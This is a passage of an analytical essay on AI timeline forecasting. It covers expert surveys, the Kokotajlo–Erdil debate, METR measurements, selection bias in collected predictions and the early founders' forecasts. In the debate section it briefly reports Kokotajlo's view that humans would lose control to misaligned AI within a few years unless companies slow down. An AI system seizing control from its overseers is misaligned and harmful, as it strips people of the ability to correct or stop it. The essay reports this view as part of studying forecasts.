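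The survey's results are also open to doubt because only about 4% of those invited ended up in the analysis, and the survey was available only in English. But it covered people in 92 countries, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. It is a far better source on the concerns of ordinary AI researchers than a few dozen guests at a summit.

### Who is an expert on AI timelines?

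Company researchers see new systems before anyone else, and this advantage may grow. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems best at programming and research for themselves. Outside experts would then judge the pace of progress from increasingly outdated systems.

A case from late 2026 shows how much this access can matter. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR's staff estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. These specialists follow the field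 full time, but they had missed something that people inside the company could observe. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes the broader complaint that the data needed to settle how quickly AI can improve itself are inside AI companies.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asked why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own progress. The obvious answer is that the companies have a financial interest. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they assess. How other researchers read company forecasts gives that scepticism some support. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside safety researcher gave Anthropic's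 prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true, but credited the company for making a prediction at all.

One way to handle the conflict between access and interest is to separate what company staff observe from what they forecast. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research describes the present, and outsiders with enough access can check it, as METR did. Forecasting that AI will surpass everyone in three years requires the same observations plus a theory about what happens next, and an employee's access helps much less with the theory. Access helps even less with a date such as 2050, because the unreleased model of 2026 will be long obsolete by then.

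Academic researchers usually have less to gain from short timelines, but they have interests too. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. These respondents may have learned from experience what neural networks do badly, and they may also value the methods on which they built their careers. We can't tell from the percentage alone which explanation is right, so it is better to look at their reasons than to treat them as neutral judges.

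Self-selection is a more serious problem in surveys of safety leaders and people at AGI conferences. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to devote a career to preparing for it. Most safety leaders might therefore expect AGI soon whether or not it was near, in which case their agreement would be little evidence. They may still be right. Many have studied timelines for far longer than the average AI researcher, and some joined the field because an argument persuaded them. That argument deserves attention on its merits, but the number of people in these groups who accept it adds little evidence.

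Selection can also favour late dates. Philosophers who attend conferences to criticise large claims about AI tend to be sceptical. AI research as a whole, however, attracts people who think the problem can be solved, and those who come to think otherwise may leave. No pool is perfectly neutral, but a broad list of published authors is less selected for their views on timelines than any of the smaller groups.

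Knowing about AI is also different from being good at forecasting. Müller and Bostrom's respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI at 6.3 out of 9 on average, and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.9. Building a translation system gives little practice in assigning probabilities to events decades away, and almost no feedback. Superforecasters do have practice and feedback, mostly from political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. But Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Perhaps they were used to expecting little change, which works well for most world events but not for a field that was changing quickly.

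Which group to consult depends on the claim. A claim about what "AI researchers" believed needs evidence from a broad sample of AI researchers, even if company staff knew more. On how quickly AI will improve next year, company staff and people with access to their data deserve extra weight. It is a mistake to use one group's authority to support a claim about another, for example by calling 59 summit guests "experts" and letting readers assume they represent the whole field.

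### Why individuals disagree

Two people in the same group can still give dates decades apart, often because they have different milestones in mind. Mowshowitz lists several things people may mean by a timeline in late 2026, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it has some large effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

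Forecasters can still disagree widely when asked about the same milestone. The introduction to *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, gives three researchers' median estimates of how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, so neither carelessness nor confusion over definitions explains the tenfold difference.

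Experts who agree about what current models lack can still give different dates, because they may disagree about how hard the missing abilities are to develop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models cannot learn on the job as people do, and that this limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system such as GPT-6 could automate all office work. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon be good enough at AI research to help remove its own limitations. A sceptic might accept everything he says about today's models but conclude that the missing ability will take decades to invent.

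Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the research approaches that experts expected to contribute most to high-level machine intelligence and the dates they gave for its arrival. They asked about approaches before dates. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, ahead of neural networks at 40%, and about a third of respondents also chose methods that nobody yet knew of. With 170 answers and a long list of options, the survey could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason to check a person's argument rather than guess it from their speciality.

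Forecasters who accept the same measurements also differ in how far they trust the trend to continue. METR measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. If this length doubled every six months and automating programming required ten more doublings, programming would be automated in five years. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 3.3 years, but if each took 10% longer, it would take 8. If fifteen doublings were required, it would take 7.5 years at a constant pace, 4 if the doublings sped up, and about 16 if they slowed down.

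In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up, which could lead to "vastly different predictions". The forecasters therefore added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns. By November, most of their methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These dates are close together, but the methods mostly extend recent trends, so the same new obstacle could make them all wrong.

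People who expect later dates usually have such obstacles in mind. In the Forethought discussion, the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss whether AI systems that do AI research would have too little computing power for large experiments. Some of the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), show their full value only at large scale, so a researcher limited to small tests might overlook them. A shortage of data could also slow progress, or AI might excel in the laboratory and do poorly outside it. Davidson thinks neither of these would be enough to stop an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI designs better AI at an ever faster rate. Someone who disagrees with him would see a steep trend today as weak evidence about the trend five years from now.

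Much of the argument in late 2026 is over how much AI will speed up AI research. In September, the writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). By November, Patel had come to expect a large speed-up. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind after spending three months watching AI progress in fields where answers can be checked and thinking about what this meant for AI research. He now thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within months and would probably do so within a couple of years, after which a great deal of progress would fit into a single year. Anyone who expects such a speed-up will give early dates for almost every milestone, since the new AI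 researchers could work on whatever was still missing.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Two of the three participants in the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil, met again three years later. Kokotajlo was by then at the AI Futures Project and Erdil at Google DeepMind. Patel, the host, had planned a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected. The episode page, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gives both men's odds.

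Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on what an intelligence explosion would involve. Erdil described a loop in which AI gets better at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, which speeds up further improvements until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Kokotajlo used that description when stating his own view. They also agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, that civilisation needs a serious plan under either estimate, and that it is unwise to antagonise China if a global treaty may be necessary.

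They disagreed about how likely the loop is to run that far. According to Patel's summary, Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo thought the chance was more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly lower figure for a slightly longer period. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo thought that companies were close to automating AI research completely, and that once they had, limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly".

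Their disagreements extended to policy and risk. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo expected humans to lose control within a few years unless the companies slowed down substantially. They also disagreed about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current models is a good guide to that. People who agree on timelines could still disagree on these questions.

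The difference in probability is smaller than it looks. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is even odds, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. From 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely. A few surprising results could have that effect, and METR's report had already moved several other forecasters a long way.

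Yet the dates people quote from this conversation are far apart. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These are different milestones, but a moderate disagreement about the chance of an explosion could create a gap that large even for a single milestone. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about that chance. Both think an explosion would bring full automation before 2029, and that without one there would be a 37.5% chance of it by 2040. The forecaster who gives an explosion a 55% chance has a median date before 2029. For the one who gives it 20%, the chance of full automation by 2040 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 50%, so the median date is 2040. A disagreement of 35 percentage points about one event puts their median dates more than eleven years apart.

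Even a careful interviewer can misstate a guest's views. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as thinking that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AI would probably be in charge unless companies slowed down, but that he didn't think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. The claim that he expects superintelligence in 2027 also goes a little further than his opening remarks. He said then that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 but might take until 2028 or 2029, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

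## What a handful of quoted predictions can show

Even accurate quotations can give a false picture of a field if the views of the people quoted differed systematically from everyone else's. This is called selection bias. Most claims about what AI experts once believed rest on quotations, so it matters how large the bias could be.

### From a field's opinions to a list of quotations

A modern reader sees an old forecast only if someone stated it with a date, an editor printed it, later writers repeated it, and a person looking for old forecasts found it. A forecast that AI is near probably has a better chance at each step than a forecast that AI is far off.

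Most researchers left no prediction to quote. Muehlhauser (2016) found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't indicate how soon their authors expected human-level AI, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts, gives two reasons for this. The first is that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. More web pages contain the words "homeopathy works" than "homeopathy doesn't work", for example, though this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. The second is that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more to worry about, and so more reason to write a book, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

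The wish to say something surprising should also prompt people with extremely late forecasts to speak up. But many sceptics never name a year, so a list of dated predictions leaves out their views. For example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

Publishers probably prefer alarming claims too, and later writers can be just as selective. The 1970 Life article with the disputed Minsky quotation also reported that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, thought such talk was "cybernetic hoopla". Boys Who Cried AI reproduces the quotation but omits the skeptics' view.

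People who collect old forecasts can add a further bias when they decide what counts as a prediction. Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts found that one collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. The same collection also drew on answers from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It listed the first answer as a forecast of 70 years and omitted the other two, so the result depended almost entirely on the year in the question.

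Better record-keeping can fix those two errors, but not the subtler one that arises when people mention AI only if they expect it early. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing, while the other five have no reason to. Someone who read all ten books carefully would find five early forecasts and no late ones.

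### How large the distortion can be

Suppose a field has 100 members, of whom 20 expect human-level AI soon and 80 don't. Each optimist has a 25% chance of leaving a dated forecast that somebody later finds, and each sceptic has a 2.5% chance. We would expect to find 5 optimistic forecasts and 2 sceptical ones. About 71% of the forecasts we found would express a view that only 20% of the field held.

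The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of optimism among the quotations = odds of optimism in the field × (optimists' chance of leaving a quotation ÷ sceptics' chance)

In the example, the odds in the field are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 10 gives 2.5, which is 5 to 2. A historian has to work in the other direction, starting from the quotations, and usually doesn't know the ratio. The same seven quotations are compatible with very different fields:

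| Optimists' chance of leaving a quotation, compared with sceptics' | Share of the field that expects AI soon |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 83% |
| The same | 71% |
| Twice as high | 56% |
| Five times as high | 33% |
| Ten times as high | 20% |
| Twenty times as high | 11% |

Small advantages at each step can multiply into a ratio of ten. If optimists were 1.8 times as likely as sceptics to get through each of the four steps, they would be about 10.5 times as likely to get through all of them.

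Finding more quotations wouldn't help if the ratio stayed the same. In a field of 10,000 people with the same mix of views, a searcher would expect to find 500 optimistic statements and 200 sceptical ones, and 71% of the statements would still be optimistic. A statistical test could make matters worse. Seven people drawn at random from the original field would include at least five optimists only about 0.3% of the time, so a reader who treated the quotations as a random sample would confidently reject the true figure of 20%.

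If the seven quotations are genuine and come from seven different people, at least 5% of the field expected AI soon and at least 2% didn't. That refutes any claim that nobody, or everybody, expected it. But the share who expected AI soon could be anywhere from 5% to 98%, so the quotations can't show whether there was a consensus.

### The MIRI collection

The best-known collection of AI predictions has 257 entries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to compile it by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the 95 entries with timelines for human-level AI to test several popular beliefs about AI forecasters.

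Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. When a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. When the forecast was for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date without adjustment. These choices can greatly affect the recorded dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, though the forecasters probably meant much the same thing.

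The most common forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than non-experts, and that both groups might be arriving at their dates through similar psychological processes. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

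With so few predictions, however, the two groups could differ a lot without anyone noticing. The margin of error on the gap between 34% and 39% is about 20 percentage points, even if we treat the predictions as random samples. Selection could also produce the cluster without any shared psychology, because people who expect AI in twenty years may be more likely to publish a date than those who expect it in eighty.

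Armstrong and Sotala found less support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is too few for a law, but there might still be a mild tendency, because Armstrong and Sotala did not say how many to expect by chance. AI Impacts later checked whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits, as the law implies, and found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

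They also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. Because the two sets had similar waiting times, they inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that a prediction can fail early only if its deadline is early. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Those six would have an average waiting time of 16.7 years, compared with 20 for all nine, even though the forecasts were the same each time. If the failures in a real collection have waiting times similar to those of the whole collection, the mix of forecasts has probably changed over time.

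AI Impacts avoided this problem by comparing forecasts made before and after 2000, and found that both groups predicted AI in a similar number of years. Most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about long-term trends. The six statements from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. They all predicted AI in less than 30 years, while the median answer in a 1972 poll of more than sixty researchers was 50 years.

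### Who was in the collection

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 by source. He counted 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 in the remaining category, "other".

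Those four figures add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser also writes that the first three categories contain about 70% of the forecasts. They contain 46, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the figure for "other" should almost certainly be 19.

If so, nearly three quarters of a collection that covers sixty years came from two social circles and one series of interviews. The futurists had read one another's posts for years, so 18 similar forecasts from them are much weaker evidence than 18 from strangers. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a historian, a neurobiologist and a Fields Medal winner. He asked them all roughly the same questions within a short period, which makes the interviews closer to a survey. But they reflect opinion in 2011–2012, and many of the interviewees weren't AI researchers.

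The search probably favoured these groups. MIRI had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He came across several suitable forecasts that weren't in the collection.

To estimate how far volunteered statements differ from survey answers, AI Impacts matched seven surveys with statements in the collection by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date 2 years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. Their rough estimate is that volunteered statements are too early by about a decade or less.

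This is a modest bias for such uncertain forecasts, but the comparison can't measure all of it. Both groups include only people who gave dates, which leaves out anyone who had no opinion or thought the question silly. The kind of expert also seems to matter more than whether the expert volunteered. Among statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years.

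Quotations and surveys also share a bias, because AI research attracts people who are hopeful about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes experts' predicted dates decades too early. That would be a reason to doubt their predictions, but it wouldn't affect whether a claim about what they believed is true.

### Checking a single quotation

Before using a quotation as evidence of even one person's view, a reader should find the original source, read the quotation in context, find out when the person said it and look for later changes of mind. Muehlhauser often found that later accounts differed from the original sources, and noted that much of the MIRI collection came from the later accounts. These checks are easier when the forecaster is alive and publishes regularly, and press reports about Daniel Kokotajlo in 2026 show how much difference the checks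 can make.

In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave his new date for superintelligence as about 2034. On 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that he had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

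Several newspapers presented 2034 as Kokotajlo's own view, but the original source, the AI Futures Project, gives December 2030. The 2034 figure probably came from the project's website, where a notice explained that the default forecast used the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland.

Anyone who read the context would have caught two more mistakes. Voss gave 2034 as the date for AGI and, in the next paragraph, for superintelligence, which is normally a more demanding milestone. The starting point of 2027 was also wrong, again because Kokotajlo's most likely year was mistaken for his median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note about this near the top of *AI 2027* in November 2025, well before the newspaper stories.

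Voss dated the revision to January, but the October headline made it sound new. By then Kokotajlo had changed his mind in the opposite direction. His project tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, he moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his AGI median about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that his Automated Coder median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030.

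The August date isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The forecasters had been unclear about whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown. In August, AI Futures Project announced that they would now assume AI was developing as fast as was technically feasible, which may explain some of the second shift. Even so, a reader of the October headline would have thought Kokotajlo was becoming more sceptical, when his forecasts had been getting earlier for at least six months.

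In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist by December 2030. By April, he had moved this date to around mid-2029. Unlike "AGI back to 2034", this account specifies the milestone, the probability and when he held each view.

Even the forecaster's own list of past views needs checking. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts puts his median at 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. But the 2018 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for AGI by 2040. The late 2020 entry comes from a remark about when the "point of no return" would arrive, and the November 2023 entry from a forecast about automating remote jobs. The list is good evidence that he moved his forecast much earlier, but not that he gave those exact dates for the same milestone.

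### Lists of failed predictions

Public lists of AI predictions save readers from searching, but they introduce their own selection bias. Boys Who Cried AI marks 20 of its 34 entries as closed and explains why each of those was wrong. As its name suggests, the site exists to collect failed predictions, so this record doesn't show that AI forecasters are always wrong. Nearly all its entries predict rapid progress, so the site is unlikely to include someone who wrongly said that a machine would never do something.

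The entries also come from a small number of famous people. Eight people account for 17 of the 34, and Elon Musk alone made three. Some of the deadlines aren't in the quotations. For instance, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The site gave this prediction a deadline of 2021 and judged that it had failed.

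AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is more careful. It states how it will grade each forecast, links to evidence and includes a successful forecast, Yudkowsky's side of a bet about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But despite its title, the site had only 11 forecasts in September 2026, chosen from "the loudest public predictions". Of the five that had been settled, one was right and four were wrong, which is very weak evidence about the accuracy of quieter predictions.

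Grading a prediction can also replace the original claim with a different one. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Both ledgers count this as a failure because the number of radiologists has grown. The headcount is a fair test of his career advice, but it doesn't show whether his forecast about performance was wrong, since hospitals could keep employing radiologists even if a machine read scans better.

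Todd scored groups of forecasters and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since most of them had expected slower progress than occurred. He covered only 18 months, whereas the entries in Boys Who Cried AI go back to 1958, so both could be right about their own periods. But a scorer who starts with a group can find people who were too cautious, and a list of bold claims would almost never include them.

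### Choosing the sample first

Researchers can avoid selection bias by deciding whose opinions to examine before finding out what they are. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) used this approach to test the claim that scientists in the 1970s agreed the Earth was about to cool. People who doubt warnings about climate change often make this claim, and they can quote magazine articles from the time, such as Newsweek's "The Cooling World" (1975).

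They set out to find the peer-reviewed papers from 1965 to 1979 that bore on the question, rather than scientists who had predicted cooling. They searched electronic journal archives and followed up references. A paper qualified if it projected future climate change or discussed an influence on climate that mattered over decades to a century. They classified each paper by whether it pointed towards cooling, warming or neither.

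| Papers, 1965–1979 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 10% |
| Neutral | 20 | 28% |
| Warming | 44 | 62% |

Someone who wanted to prove that scientists predicted cooling could have quoted all seven cooling papers accurately and impressed readers who didn't know about the 64 other papers. The cooling papers received only about 12% of the citations, so they weren't unusually influential.

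The study is strong evidence against a consensus on cooling but weaker evidence for one on warming, because 62% falls short of the usual 70–80% thresholds. If we leave out the neutral papers, the share rises to 86%, but that describes only the papers that took a side. The counts are also of papers rather than scientists, some of whom may have written several while others wrote none.

A historian could study AI timelines by taking every paper from a major AI conference in a given year and recording whether it contained a forecast and, if so, the milestone and date. If there were too many papers, a random sample would do. If 20% of all the papers forecast early AI, a random sample of 50 would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, an accuracy that no number of volunteered quotations could guarantee.

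The main difficulty is that most of the papers would probably give no date. The historian should report how many, because a table with 3 optimistic papers, 1 sceptical paper and 96 with no date gives a very different impression from "75% of forecasts were optimistic". But the historian couldn't tell from those 96 papers whether their authors privately expected AI in ten years, in a hundred or never, since someone would have had to ask them at the time.

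## What AI researchers expected from 1956 to the early 2000s

In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 people in or near the field of AI, which had existed under that name since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For the years between the workshop and the poll, the claim that AI's founders agreed on a date about twenty years away rests mostly on quotations from four men: Herbert Simon, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy.

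### The founders' predictions

Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" dates from 1960, so his twenty-year deadline was 1980. People often date it to 1965, probably because he reprinted the essay containing it in a book that year.

The sentence comes from a passage about jobs. As Muehlhauser points out, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many kinds of work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving non-routine problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

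But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. Suppose a machine can type 20 letters or dig 4 holes in an hour, while a person can type 2 letters or dig 1 hole. In the time it takes to dig a hole, the machine could type 5 letters and the person only 2, so it makes sense to leave the digging to people. Simon also distinguished what would be possible "technologically" from what would happen economically, and his famous sentence was about technology. Taken literally, he predicted that machines would match people's abilities by 1980, but not that they would be cheaper than people, which HLMI also requires.

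In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", but he gave no date. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, though it took forty. Many early researchers thought that whatever made someone good at chess was the core of general intelligence, so anyone who believed that and expected a computer champion by 1967 had a reason to expect human-level AI soon afterwards.

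Good was the only one of the four to give something like a probability with his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. He was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put that chance at 70%, and 20 years was his median, he gave only a 35% chance by 1979. In 1965 he said that a machine far cleverer than any person would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Between 1962 and 1970 his best guess became sixteen years later, moving to about 1994.

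Minsky was less definite than people remember. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He could expect to live perhaps another forty years, so this was compatible with a date around 2000, but he claimed only that it was possible. He was much firmer in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which suggests the 1990s.

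The evidence for McCarthy's early optimism comes from later accounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy himself said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

By the 1970s McCarthy was giving a very different answer. Muehlhauser traced the remark that AI would take "five to 500 years" to 1977, but McCarthy was already using that range in April 1972, when he told Michie that some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. Such a wide range is compatible with very different opinions. If he thought every year from 5 to 500 was equally likely, he gave human-level AI a 3% chance within twenty years. If he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 5–50 years was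 as likely as 50–500, the chance was 30%.

### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme prediction attributed to any of the founders is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Darrach added that other researchers found this a little hopeful and often said "give us 15 years".

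Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Bert Raphael, another researcher, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the article described things Darrach had never seen, and that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

The article also contains errors that can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. A reporter who exaggerated a robot's abilities that much could easily have exaggerated a scientist's prediction.

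Minsky's later account of what he had expected is not reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made up the quotation and that he himself had shared McCarthy's "realism", which he remembered as a range of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. That range is also hard to reconcile with his 1967 prediction that the problem would be mostly solved within a generation. His denial at the time is still good evidence that he never said "three to eight years".

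Anyone who rejects the Minsky quotation should be equally wary of the rest of Darrach's article, because he is also the source for "Give us 15 years" and for the sceptics who spoke of "cybernetic hoopla". Discarding the article would remove the optimists' most dramatic forecast from the evidence, along with some anonymous sceptics.

### Doubts and later dates

Optimists and doubters argued in public at a panel discussion in 1961. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, had given a cautious lecture on what computers could do. McCarthy objected that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

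Claude Shannon, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop, told the same audience about a chart by the mathematician Ed Moore that arranged scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. It ranged from those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly to the optimistic side of the centre, and Shannon placed Pierce almost exactly in the middle. The chart shows that people in the field knew they disagreed about what computers could do, although it didn't address dates.

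Shannon thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. In 1963 he predicted that the next ten or twenty years would bring "remarkable advances" in programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells. Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not expect human-level AI within a few decades, based on these remarks and on Shannon's view that a machine takeover was a distant problem.

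Some groups also made cautious forecasts. In a widely read paper of 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would take until 1980 for machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance". Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do by the same year. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for about 15 years before machines could manage alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

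A Delphi study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, produced later dates than Simon's. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked a panel on automation when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. Between the previous round and the final one, the median answer moved from 1995 to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Some of the narrowing may have come from clearer wording, since Gordon and Helmer had added a note that "comprehend" referred only to the machine's ability to answer the questions.

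A machine that could do any work a person can do would presumably do well on an IQ test, though perhaps not reach a score that so few people reach. Yet about three quarters of the panel gave 1984 or later for the test alone, which was after Simon's deadline for machines doing all human work. The panel is weak evidence of what AI researchers in particular expected, because the study's six panels averaged only 14.5 returned questionnaires each per round, and about half of all the respondents were RAND staff or consultants.

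Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms were largely correct and that AI researchers barely responded to them. Dreyfus was a philosopher, so his own view isn't evidence for or against a consensus among AI researchers. But he had good reason to quote researchers who shared his doubts, and Muehlhauser mentions only one he named, Shannon. This suggests that few researchers had expressed such doubts in print, although many more may have held them.

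### Michie's poll

Michie reported the results of his poll in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (*Nature*, 1973). He described the participants as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", but did not explain how he had chosen them or how many had declined to take part.

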